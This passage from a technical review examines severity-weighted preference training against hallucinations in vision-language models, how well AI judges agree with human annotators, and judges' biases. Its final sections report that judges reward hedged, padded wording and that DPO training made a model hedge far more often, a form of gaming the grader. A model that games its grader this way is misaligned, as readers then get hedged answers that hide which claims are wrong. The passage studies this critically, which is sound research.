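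On this scale, "it seems to be about 3:13" would score lower than "it is 3:13", even though the clock shows no time. Training on such a score could teach a model to hedge invented details instead of leaving them out. Severity on this scale can also change separately from the hallucination rate. When Hong and colleagues used five increasingly forceful prompts, Qwen2-VL-7B's average severity fell between the second and third, while its hallucination rate fell between the third and fourth.

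The four definitions would score the errors in the example roughly as follows. The last column applies Hong and colleagues' scale somewhat more broadly than they designed it for, which was questions about a single missing detail.

| Error | Damage to understanding (1–3) | Stubbornness | Accuracy (4 is best) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented child | 3 | 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8 | 1 or 2 | 4 |
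| B: each wrong colour | 1 | 0.5, 1 or 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| C: dog on the bench | 2 | 0.5, 1 or 1.5 | 2 | 4 |

### From sentences to whole answers

DPO works with whole answers, so the sentence scores have to be combined. HSA-DPO averages them over all *T* sentences of the rejected answer, including the accurate ones:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \text{HS}_j$$

HS_j is the severity score of sentence *j*. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani and colleagues instead define severity as the average over only the errors that have a score. This turns B from the worst of the three faulty answers into the mildest:

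| Answer | Sentences | Error scores | Average over all sentences | Average over errors only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When severity is averaged over all sentences, B ranks as the worst answer because two of its three sentences contain a small error. A's invented child is a major error, but A also has five accurate sentences, which lower its score to 0.5. With only one accurate sentence besides the one about the child, A would score 1.5 for the same error. Xiao and colleagues divide by the number of sentences because a sum would tend to make long answers look worse, as RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims does.

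The average over errors has a different flaw, because an extra mistake can lower it. If A also got the colour of the coat wrong, its average would drop from 3 to 2, the same as C's. Under HSA-DPO's rule, its score would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

HD-DPO also leaves out accurate sentences, but it gives longer faulty sentences more weight:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} t_j\, ws_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} t_j}$$

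*K* is the number of faulty sentences, *t_j* is the number of tokens in sentence *j*, and *ws_j* is that sentence's severity score. Suppose the trained model never recognizes the wrong coat colour in B, which gives a severity score of 1.5, but immediately recognizes the wrong dog colour, which gives 0.5. The coat sentence has 11 words and the dog sentence has 7. Counting each word as one token, B's score is (11 × 1.5 + 7 × 0.5) / 18, or 1.11. The coat error gets more weight in this average because its sentence also mentions the man and the bench, although those details don't affect how serious the error is.

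### Multiplying the rejected answer's term

HSA-DPO puts the severity score inside the DPO loss, where it multiplies the term for the rejected answer. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - S\,h_l)\big)$$

As before, *h* is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, with *w* for the preferred answer and *l* for the rejected one. HD-DPO uses the same formula with its own score *s*. Plain DPO is the special case in which the score is always 1.

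Xiao and colleagues want answers with more severe hallucinations to receive stronger penalties. The gradient shows how strong the penalties are. Each training step changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(h_w - S\,h_l)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m) - S\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)\big]$$

The terms in square brackets raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's. Before the first step, *h* is 0 for both answers, so the factor in front of the brackets is the same for every pair. At this point, the push towards the preferred answer is the same as in plain DPO, and the push against the rejected answer is *S* times as strong.

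In the example, HSA-DPO would start by penalizing B at 67% of plain DPO's strength, A at 50%, and C at 40%. An answer gets a stronger penalty than in plain DPO only if it has more severity points than sentences. A six-sentence answer would need at least seven points, such as two major errors and a minor one. Most descriptions with only one or two errors therefore get a weaker penalty than in plain DPO. Severe errors get a stronger penalty than mild ones, but only in answers of similar length.

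This comparison can reverse later in training. As the rejected answer becomes less likely, the factor in front of the brackets shrinks, but more slowly when *S* is low. If *S* is 0.5, β is 0.1 and the preferred answer's probability has not changed, HSA-DPO's push against the rejected answer becomes the stronger one once that answer's log-probability has fallen by about 18.

Xiao and colleagues' released code is consistent with the printed formula. By default, it applies the score only to the rejected answer, with β at 0.1. Alqahtani and colleagues, who followed the released training path, also describe the score as multiplying the rejected answer's log-probability under both the trained model and the reference model. If the score multiplied the loss of the whole pair instead, it would strengthen or weaken the push toward the preferred answer along with the push away from the rejected one.

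When the preferred answer is a rewrite, multiplying only one side also affects the text that both answers share. Suppose the corrected version of A only omits the child, so both versions begin with the same three accurate sentences. In plain DPO, the pushes for and against these sentences cancel. With an *S* of 0.5, half of the upward push remains, so training also makes the three sentences more likely. This resembles ordinary imitation of a good answer, which also helped in Chen and colleagues' RRHF-V experiments.

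A score above 1 reverses the side effect. If HD-DPO gave the child its top score of 1.8, training would make the three accurate sentences before it less likely.

HSA-DPO might therefore beat plain DPO simply because its scores are usually below 1. Comparing only these two methods can't show whether that is the reason or whether the differences in severity help. One test would be to give every pair the same weight, say 0.5, and see whether the results are just as good.

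HD-DPO also applies its score to the image. An object detector finds the regions that correspond to the corrected sentences, and the program multiplies the vectors for those regions by *s*. Xu and colleagues describe this as directing more attention to regions where the model tends to hallucinate. But a score below 1 makes the vectors smaller, so for mild errors it may reduce attention to those regions.

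### Margins and sentence weights

Alqahtani and colleagues tried a gentler way to include severity. They leave the two answers' terms alone and subtract a margin from the gap between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l - \lambda \bar{S})\big), \qquad \bar{S} = \frac{\min(S, 3)}{3}$$

A pair with a more severe rejected answer needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. This avoids the side effect on shared sentences, because severity changes the pushes on both answers by the same factor.

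But the margin is tiny at the paper's settings, a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1. A rejected answer with the maximum severity of 3 gets a margin of 0.5, which becomes 0.05 when multiplied by β. At the start of training, the factor σ in the gradient is then 0.512 instead of 0.5, so the gradient is about 2.5% larger than in plain DPO. With a severity of 1, it is less than 1% larger. Severity could hardly make a visible difference with a loss this close to plain DPO.

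OPA-DPO weights individual sentences. When it computes an answer's log-probability, it multiplies each token's contribution by a weight *W* that depends on GPT-4V's score for the sentence:

$$\log \pi^{\text{hw}}(y \mid x, m) = \sum_i W_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, m, y_{<i})$$

| GPT-4V's score | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accurate | 2.5 |
| 3 | Minor error | 2.0 |
| 2 | Major error | 1.5 |
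| 1 | Completely wrong | 1.0 |

These weighted log-probabilities replace the ordinary ones when the loss compares the original answer with its corrected version. Yang and colleagues write that they want to concentrate training on the faulty passages and their corrections. Yet they give accurate sentences the highest weight and completely wrong ones the lowest, and they don't explain why.

The high weight for accurate sentences probably matters less than it seems. GPT-4V leaves these sentences unchanged, so they appear in both the original and the corrected answer. Those before the first correction cancel out, whatever their weight. For later ones, the probabilities differ only because the preceding text has changed.

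The order among the faulty sentences matters more. A wrong colour would get a weight of 2.0 per token, and an invented child 1.0 or 1.5. One possible justification is that a small correction changes only a word or two and so contributes little to the difference between the two answers, whereas a replaced sentence differs in almost every word. A higher weight for small corrections would partly make up for this. If this guess is right, the weights compensate for the size of the edits rather than reflect how bad the errors are.

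None of these formulas quite fits pairs of sampled answers, because the preferred answer in such a pair can contain hallucinations too. If a judge preferred C to A, HSA-DPO would weight the training against A by A's score and ignore the misplaced dog in C. A margin could use the difference between the two answers' scores instead. HSA-DPO's code has an option to apply a score to the preferred answer as well, but it is off by default.

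### Results compared with plain DPO

The table shows the share of answers with an invented object for models trained with and without severity information. Xu and colleagues' figures come from a separate CHAIR test, not Object HalBench.

| Study and trained model | Object HalBench, without | Object HalBench, with | AMBER, without | AMBER, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
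| Xiao and colleagues, Qwen-VL-Chat | 14.3% | 11.0% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.6% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.0% | 13.0% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 18.3% | 16.3% | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, HSA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7% | 38.0% | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, margin, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7% | 36.0% | 25.2% | 25.5% |

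HSA-DPO did better than plain DPO for both models and on both benchmarks in Xiao and colleagues' tests, but the gaps are small. If Object HalBench was run on 300 descriptions, the number Yang and colleagues use, the gap between 6.7% and 5.3% would be four answers. On AMBER's 1,004 images, the gap between 15.5% and 13.4% is about 21 answers. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, a gap of that size would arise by chance almost one time in five.

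Finding the errors accurately enough to correct them made a far bigger difference than knowing how severe they were. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the sentence-by-sentence feedback with coarse feedback from GPT-4V, the hallucination rates were 17.0% on Object HalBench and 27.3% on AMBER. When LLaVA rewrote the answers without a list of detected errors, the rates were 42.1% and 32.4%.

Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-4V rate the severity of the trained models' hallucinations from 0 to 3. HSA-DPO scored 0.60 and plain DPO 0.65, a reduction of about 8%, while the hallucination rates fell by 21% on Object HalBench and 14% on AMBER. If the method mainly removed the worst errors, severity should fall more than the rates. However, the severity rating may not be very sensitive, since the model trained on coarse feedback scored 0.67, almost the same as plain DPO, despite hallucinating far more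 often.

The overall reductions in this paper's abstract don't match its results table. According to the abstract, HSA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate by 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER. The table's figures give reductions of 89% on Object HalBench (from 46.3% to 5.3%) and 63% on AMBER (from 36.4% to 13.4%). The table's figures before training may also come from the wrong model. The released code trains the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but the AMBER figures before training match those that Han and colleagues give for the 7-billion version. Neither problem affects the comparison between HSA-DPO and plain DPO.

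Xu and colleagues added the parts of HD-DPO one at a time, with 5,000 training examples in each run:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Answers with an invented object (CHAIR) | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.3% | 58% |
| Plain DPO, random images | 6.1% | 51% |
| Plain DPO, selected images | 5.6% | 49% |
| Severity added to the loss | 4.5% | 44% |
| Severity also applied to image regions | 4.1% | 41% |

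Xu and colleagues selected images for which the model's description became much less certain, or matched its image much less well, after noise was added to the image. They expected these images to produce more severe hallucinations.

Plain DPO on random images achieved most of the reduction in the rate of invented objects, and each later step helped a little. Adding severity to the loss lowered the rate by another 1.1 percentage points. The improvement on MMHal-Bench looks larger, but it amounts to about five answers because the benchmark is so small.

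In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained separate models on 1,000 examples of each type of error, which gives some evidence on whether object errors deserve extra weight. Training on object errors lowered the CHAIR rate from 47.3% to 36.7%. Training on attribute errors helped almost as much (37.7%), while training on position errors (42.0%) or action errors (43.0%) helped less. CHAIR counts only objects, so it favours training on object errors. On MMHal-Bench, which covers more types of error, training on object errors and training on position errors both gave a hallucination rate of 53%. These results only weakly support treating an invented object as worse than a misplaced one.

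OPA-DPO also did better with weighting, but Yang and colleagues removed two sets of weights at once, so the gain could come from either. One set was based on GPT-4V's accuracy score. The other tripled the weight of sentences with image recognition errors in a separate part of the loss that trains the model to rely on the image. The accuracy weights are also higher for milder errors, so even a clear gain from them would not show that training should concentrate on the worst hallucinations.

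Alqahtani and colleagues' comparison of HSA-DPO with plain DPO is the closest to an independent replication. Both runs used the same training settings and the 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues released. HSA-DPO did slightly worse on Object HalBench, by the equivalent of one answer out of 300. On AMBER it did better by 0.1 percentage points, or one image.

The replication isn't exact. Alqahtani and colleagues trained a smaller model for one pass through the data, whereas the released code defaults to two. Even plain DPO worked much less well in their tests, lowering the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 53.0% to 37.7%. A longer run might have shown a difference. They also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary with the random seed.

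The margin version did best on Object HalBench, at 36.0%, but it changed the training pairs as well as the loss. Two judges, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, checked whether each rewrite was better than the original answer, and a pair stayed if either judge approved it. The rest went to LLaVA-1.5-7B for repair, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the repairs. This left 8,062 pairs.

A second margin run used the same loss, but the judges' prompt also contained two worked examples. With these examples, the judges initially rejected 1,254 pairs instead of 568, and 7,874 pairs remained after repairs. The model trained on these pairs had a rate of 40.3% on Object HalBench, which is worse than plain DPO. The two margin runs differ by 4.3 percentage points, although both treat severity the same way. That difference is larger than the one between either run and plain DPO, so the 36.0% can't be credited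 to the severity margin.

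## How well judges agree with human annotators

Every pipeline that uses a judge relies on the judge's labels being mostly right. Researchers check this by having people label some of the same answers. Judges agree with people more than nine times in ten when the judge has a known correct answer to compare against. They agree much less often on open-ended answers without such a reference, but people often disagree with each other on those answers too.

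### Questions with a known answer

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to label the answers of eight vision-language models to 10,000 questions, two-thirds of them yes-or-no. GPT-4 received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the model had hallucinated. Three experts independently labelled 200 cases, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of them.

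*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about objects that are absent but look like something in the picture. In one photo a person holds a newspaper, and the question is whether "the magazine" is mainly in the upper or the lower half. The correct answer is that there is no magazine. The judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, checks each answer against the expected one. It agreed with human graders on 95.5% of 200 answers, which they graded without knowing its labels. Agreement was lowest, at 92%, for questions like the one about the magazine.

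In a third comparison, *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) had models describe picture puzzles before solving them. GPT-5.2 compared each description with a human-verified reference text and passed or failed it. The judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions, ranging from 89.0% for those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 97.1% for those by LLaVA-1.6. Missing details also counted as failures, so this label covers more than hallucination.

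Percentages like these can be high because one label is common. GPT-4 found hallucinations in about 11% of the answers that Kogilathota and colleagues collected, so a judge that never reported any would be right about 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring two annotators' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more annotators. If people and GPT-4 each found hallucinations in 11% of the 200 cases, 97% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.85. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report a similar kappa, 0.86, with raw agreement four points lower, because passes and failures were about equally common in their data and chance agreement was therefore lower.

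The three experts in the GPT-4 comparison agreed with one another at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. On questions this narrow, then, the judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

A second judge may not catch many of the first one's mistakes. In the puzzle study, GPT-5.2 and people gave different labels to about 75 descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8, which labelled the same descriptions as a check, differed from GPT-5.2 on only about 27. Since the only labels are pass and fail, both judges must have disagreed with people on at least about 48 descriptions. People may have been wrong about some of these, but the two judges share many errors even though they come from different companies.

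Graders that differ little overall can also disagree a lot about a particular kind of answer. Wang and colleagues regraded the answers of ten models with GPT-5.4-mini. On the questions about lookalike objects, seven models' scores changed by less than three percentage points, but Seed-2.0-Lite fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, and from second place to fourth. This model often answered that the object was absent and then gave its position anyway, and GPT-5.4-mini graded such answers more strictly. A pipeline that ranks sampled answers could have the same problem, because answers from one model tend to follow similar patterns.

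In all three studies, the judge had a correct answer or a reference text to compare with. The judges in RLAIF-V and ViPSy have only the image, so these agreement figures are weak evidence of how well those judges work.

### How often people disagree

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers in four languages to questions about images. Five vision-language models wrote 18,400 of them. The other 1,600 are human-written answers with deliberate mistakes, including translations. Three annotators read each answer and marked every passage that the image did not support.

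Annotators often disagreed about whether an answer contained any hallucination. Mickus and colleagues measured this with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers, which, with two possible labels, means that two annotators agreed on about 70% of them. For answers by Qwen3-VL, alpha was 0.30, or about 65% agreement.

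Some of the disagreement comes from facts that the image suggests but does not prove. The guidelines told annotators to mark "Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture showed an ordinary tropical beach, but to accept "Paris" if the Eiffel Tower was in the background. Between these extremes, annotators had to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) trained judges on this dataset and found that annotators had marked some correctly identified places as hallucinations because nothing in the picture named them.

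Annotators agreed even less about where an error begins and ends. One model said a black sheep was grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked this as a hallucination, but one marked the entire answer, another about two-thirds of it, and the third just over half, in four separate passages. Across the dataset, Ehsan and colleagues found that 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three annotators.

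The deliberate mistakes were easier to agree on. Alpha was 0.57 for the human-written answers, which corresponds to agreement on just under 80% of them. The writers were told to include one type of error per answer and to make sure it was visible from the image alone. A judge tested on inserted errors may therefore look more reliable than it is on a model's own mistakes.

### Judges on open-ended answers

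Mickus and colleagues also tested a judge, Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. It received the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of six labels: no hallucination, an invention, a misdescription, misread text, a wrong count, or another error. A label counted as correct if at least one of the three annotators had chosen it. Even by this lenient standard, the judge correctly labelled only 46% to 57% of each model's answers, and 66% of the human-written ones.

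In answers it had picked out as likely hallucinations, the judge often reported errors where annotators found none. It also missed many errors that annotators found in randomly chosen answers.

Detectors trained on the human labels did better. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which 27 teams built detectors for the SHEEP data. For each character of an answer, a detector had to estimate how likely it was to be part of a hallucination. Averaged over the four languages, the best results were:

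- a correlation of 0.58 with the share of annotators who marked each character
- a correlation of 0.46 when the type of error also had to match
- an overlap of 0.51 between the characters the detector marked and those that any annotator marked, as a share of all characters marked by either

The average overlap between two annotators was 0.42 on the answers that Gemma3-27B had selected. This isn't directly comparable with the detectors' 0.51, because the competition compared each detector with the combined marks of all three annotators. But it suggests that a score near 1 is out of reach on this data.

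Depending on the language, the detectors found no errors in 31% to 46% of the test answers, while human annotators found none in 16% to 26%. A judge that misses errors in this way would treat many faulty answers as equally good.

The competition's rankings are a poor guide to which detector would make the best judge. When Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test answers, the top English system's rank varied between first and tenth.

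Ehsan and colleagues, whose system came first in three of the four languages, combined five judges and kept only characters that at least two had flagged. They trained four of the judges on the human labels and gave the fifth a few labelled examples in its prompt. In a separate test, they counted how many of the three annotators had marked each character:

| Judges that flagged the character | Average number of annotators who marked it | Characters |
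|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 633,649 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 86,999 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 19,838 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 9,171 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 5,968 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 5,260 |

The more judges flagged a character, the more annotators had marked it. The correlation was 0.39 for single characters and 0.51 for whole answers. But about 45% of all the marks annotators made were on text that none of the five judges had flagged (the first row), calculated by multiplying each row's average by its number of characters. The share is this high despite the first row's low average because most characters belong to that row. Many of these marks probably come from a single annotator and may be debatable.

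Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, tested more recent judges on 9,000 answers from six vision-language models. Each judge received the image, the question and the answer, and had to pick out the wrong words. The scores are F1, calculated over words:

| Judge | Answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B | Answers by Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 78.7 | 65.8 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 78.3 | 63.9 |
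| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training on labelled answers | 78.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.4 | 40.6 |

ViPSy uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B as its default judge, and the main model it trains is LLaVA-1.5-7B. Newer judges would probably find considerably more of LLaVA's errors. Training a mid-sized open-weight judge on labelled answers helped about as much as switching to GPT-6.1-sol.

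Every judge scored lower on answers by Qwen3.5-4B, the better of the two answering models, than on LLaVA's. This is partly because false alarms reduce F1 more when real errors are rare, and only 7% of Qwen's words were wrong, compared with 16% of LLaVA's. Ranking may still become harder as the trained model improves, because the judge will have fewer errors to find but just as many chances to raise false alarms.

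These scores only partly measure agreement with people, because GPT-6.1-sol and Claude 5.0 Opus labelled the words, this time with the correct answer available. They agreed completely on 83% of the answers. Shi and colleagues accepted those labels without a routine human check, and people reviewed the rest. GPT-6.1-sol's own score may be too high, because its earlier labels helped to define which words were wrong. The answers also average only about ten words, far shorter than the descriptions that most training pipelines rank.

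A reference answer helped here too, raising the trained Qwen judge's score on Qwen3.5-4B's answers from 64.5 to 70.2. This fits with the high agreement on narrow questions, where judges always had something to compare the answer with.

Judges detected some kinds of error much better than others. The trained Qwen judge scored about 80 on questions about counting and about text in the image, but only about 60 on questions about size and shape. Ehsan and colleagues' five judges also did best on misread text and wrong counts, and worse on inventions and misdescriptions, which together make up over 80% of the errors in SHEEP. An answer with a wrong number may therefore be ranked as worse than one with a wrong shape simply because the judge missed the wrong shape.

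### From claim errors to ranking errors

Detecting errors is not enough to rank faulty answers. In the example of the man and his dog, a judge that only detects whether an answer contains a hallucination can rank D above A, B and C, but it can't order those three. A judge that counts errors can also rank A and C above B, but it would have to compare the severity of their errors to separate A from C.

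The exact location of an error matters less for ranking. The three annotators marked different parts of the answer about the sheep, but presumably all of them would have ranked it below an accurate answer.

Counting does require the judge to be right about many claims at once, and its mistakes add up. Suppose two answers contain *n* claims each. All the claims in one answer are true, and the other answer has one false claim. The judge labels each claim wrongly with probability *e*, independently of the others. The numbers of rejected claims are then

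$$X \sim \text{Bin}(n, e), \qquad Y \sim \text{Bin}(n-1, e) + \text{Bernoulli}(1-e)$$

*X* is the number of claims the judge rejects in the accurate answer, where every rejection is a mistake. *Y* is the number it rejects in the faulty answer, which includes any mistaken rejections among the *n* − 1 true claims, plus one if the judge catches the false claim. The order is right if *Y* is larger than *X* and wrong if *Y* is smaller. If they are equal, the answers tie, and RLAIF-V would not pair them.

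| Claims per answer | Errors per claim | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Wrong order among untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 74% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 7 | 10% | 63% | 26% | 11% | 15% |
| 7 | 20% | 53% | 24% | 22% | 30% |
| 20 | 5% | 63% | 23% | 14% | 18% |
| 20 | 10% | 57% | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| 20 | 20% | 52% | 15% | 33% | 39% |

A judge that is right about 90% of claims would put 15% of the untied pairs in the wrong order if the answers had seven claims each, and 30% if they had twenty. Guessing would get 50% wrong. The extra claims are all true, but they raise the error rate because each one is another chance for a false alarm.

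The judge ranks two answers much more accurately if they share most of their claims and it treats each shared claim the same way both times, because any mistake about a shared claim then affects both scores equally. Suppose the only difference is that one answer correctly says the dog is at the man's feet and the other says it is on the bench. The judge reverses the order only if it rejects the true position and accepts the false one. With an error rate of 10%, it reverses the order in 1% of cases, gives a tie in 18% and ranks the answers correctly in 81%.

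Real pairs should fall between these two cases. Sampled answers from one model partly overlap, and a judge may react differently to the same fact in different words. When Yu and colleagues had people check pairs in RLAIF-V, agreement ranged from 66.7% to 96.7%, depending on how the pipeline produced the rankings.

Judges are also more likely to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. PVFH-Bench includes simple questions about whether an object is in the image, much like RLAIF-V's questions about claims. Across 15 test runs with ten models, answers were right 97% of the time when the object was present, but 78% when it was absent and something similar was there. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of true claims and missed 22% of false ones, it would put two separate answers with seven claims each in the right order 68% of the time, tie them 27% of the time and reverse them 5% of the time,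 so more pairs would be lost to ties than reversed. Wang and colleagues chose the absent objects to be confusing, so a judge should miss fewer errors than this on ordinary answers.

Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. It fell from 78% to 44% when the question presupposed the lookalike object and asked where it was. RLAIF-V can produce similar questions. "Does the clock read around 11:20?" presupposes a clock, and if the trained model hallucinated the clock, the judge might accept that it exists. The risk is probably smaller than in PVFH-Bench because the judge can answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but not to a question about left or right.

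Letting the judge reason before it answers may not solve this problem. When Wang and colleagues tested five models on the questions that assumed a lookalike object, reasoning lowered their average accuracy from 61% to 40%. One model stated that the image contained no licence plate, but then looked for a sign that resembled one and gave the sign's position.

### Ordering errors by severity

None of these comparisons included human ratings of severity, so they show how well judges can find errors but not whether a judge would agree with people that, for example, an invented child is worse than a misplaced dog.

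In HSA-DPO, GPT-4 helped produce the severity scores and also rated the results. If GPT-4's severity ratings differ from people's, that difference would affect both the training and the evaluation.

The closest measure to a human severity rating in the SHEEP data is the number of annotators who marked a passage. In their instructions to the judges, Ehsan and colleagues call a passage "weak" if one of three annotators would mark it and "blatant" if all three would. But this number measures how obvious or undisputed an error is, not how severe it is. All three annotators might mark a grey coat described as blue, while only one notices that a child described in the background of a crowded scene isn't there. Training on such a score would put the most weight on the errors that are easiest to see.

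People may also rate severity inconsistently, because they already disagree about the type of error. In the human-written answers, annotators often labelled an intended invention as a misdescription, or the reverse. If an answer calls a newspaper a magazine, one annotator might say it invents a magazine and another that it misdescribes the newspaper. On HSA-DPO's scale, an invented element can count as a major error and a wrong detail as a minor one, so the same mistake could score 3 or 1.

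A direct test would show people pairs of answers, each containing one error, and ask which error is worse, then ask the judge the same question. Several people would have to rate each pair, because a judge can't be expected to reproduce an order that people don't agree on.

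## How judges react to style, answer order and authorship

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's shows how often the judge is wrong, but not why. Researchers look for the causes by changing something that doesn't affect an answer's accuracy, such as its wording or its place in the prompt, and checking whether the verdict changes. These tests show that judges respond to style, length, order and authorship. When one model writes all the answers, a preference for particular authors mostly cancels out, but the other biases remain.

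### Hedging and stock phrases

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues used a program to rewrite LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions without changing what the answers claimed about the image. The program hedged plain statements, changing "there is" to "there appears to be". It also added a stock opener, "Based on the visual information in the image", and a closing sentence of filler. One ten-word answer about an empty bench grew to 34 words.

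Three judges scored both versions:

| Judge | Score, original | Score, rewritten | Flagged, original | Flagged, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 54 of 96 | 51 of 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 60 of 96 | 59 of 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 61 of 96 | 58 of 96 |

All three score increases are statistically significant but small on a scale from 0 to 6. The number of answers flagged as hallucinated fell by only one to three, which could be due to chance. MMHal-Bench scores also reflect how informative an answer is, so the judges may have mistaken extra words for extra information.

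The experiment can't isolate the effect of hedging, because the program made all the edits together and lengthened the answers. The experiment also used the benchmark's standard prompts, which in the original version don't include the image. Judges that receive the image, like those in RLAIF-V and ViPSy, might react differently.

### From the labels to the trained model

GPT-4V's ratings in the VLFeedback dataset show a similar pattern. Liang and colleagues counted the hedges in pairs of answers whose word counts differed by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. Forms of "appears to be" were 1.85 times as common in the preferred answers.

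This doesn't prove that GPT-4V rewarded hedging, because the answers came from 12 models, and a model that describes images accurately may also hedge more. But Liang and colleagues also labelled VLFeedback pairs with a grounding score, their proposed replacement for judges, and found almost equal hedging in preferred and rejected answers (a ratio of 1.02). If accurate answers contained more hedges, the answers preferred under the grounding score should have contained more too, provided that accurate answers get higher grounding scores.

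After DPO training on GPT-4V's preferences, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before:

| Benchmark | Hedges before | Hedges after | Answers with a hedge, before | Answers with a hedge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

DPO can exaggerate a difference in this way because it keeps making whatever distinguishes the preferred answers more likely, rather than reproducing the ratio of 1.48. Some of the increase may also come from longer answers, since these are total counts, not rates per word.

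Hedging shouldn't directly improve a model's CHAIR scores, because CHAIR looks up object names and would still count "there appears to be a child" as a mention of a child. It could improve scores on MMHal-Bench, where a language model grades the answers. Liang and colleagues left MMHal-Bench out of their main comparison for this reason.

### Whether hedging deserves a better score

A judge may be right to score a hedged answer higher. If answer A said that a child "appears to be" standing next to the bench, the claim would still be unsupported, but the hedge would give the reader some warning. On Hong and colleagues' confidence scale, a hedged guess is also less severe than a confident one. Since the judges flagged more than half of the original MMHal-Bench answers, many of the added hedges probably weakened false statements.

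However, the program hedged true and false statements alike, so a reader can't use its hedges to tell which statements to doubt. The answer gets the colour of the bench right, so hedging it only weakens the statement. A fair judge might reward the hedge about the child but shouldn't reward the one about the bench. A better test would add only hedges and compare how the scores change for accurate and faulty answers.

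Judges of text without images have shown the opposite preference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. The judges also had a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers without the added phrases, but only 73.7% with them. For Llama-3-8B as judge, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while for GPT-4-turbo it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Human graders were about equally accurate with the phrases (87.0%) and without them (87.3%).

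"I'm not sure" expresses doubt about the whole answer, whereas "appears to be" is a common way to describe a picture, so judges may treat the two differently. The opener and the filler may also have raised the scores in the MMHal-Bench test despite the hedges. The evidence that judges reward hedging itself therefore comes mainly from the VLFeedback pairs, where the researchers observed hedging but didn't control it.

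### Ignored images and extra detail

A judge that hardly uses the image has to rely on the text. In *MM-JudgeBias* (April 2026), Lee, Park and Im tested this with 1,804 samples based on 29 benchmarks, including photographs, charts and documents. They had 26 models rate answers from 1 to 10, then changed part of the input and had them rate the same answers again.

Some changes should lower the score, such as replacing the image with a black one. For these, Lee and colleagues measured how much of the possible drop occurred:

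$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(0,\; y - \hat{y})}{y - 1}\right]$$

Here *y* is the score before the change and ŷ is the score after it. If a score falls from 9 to 5, the result is 4/8, or 0.5. If the judge detects the problem and gives the lowest score, the result is 1.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
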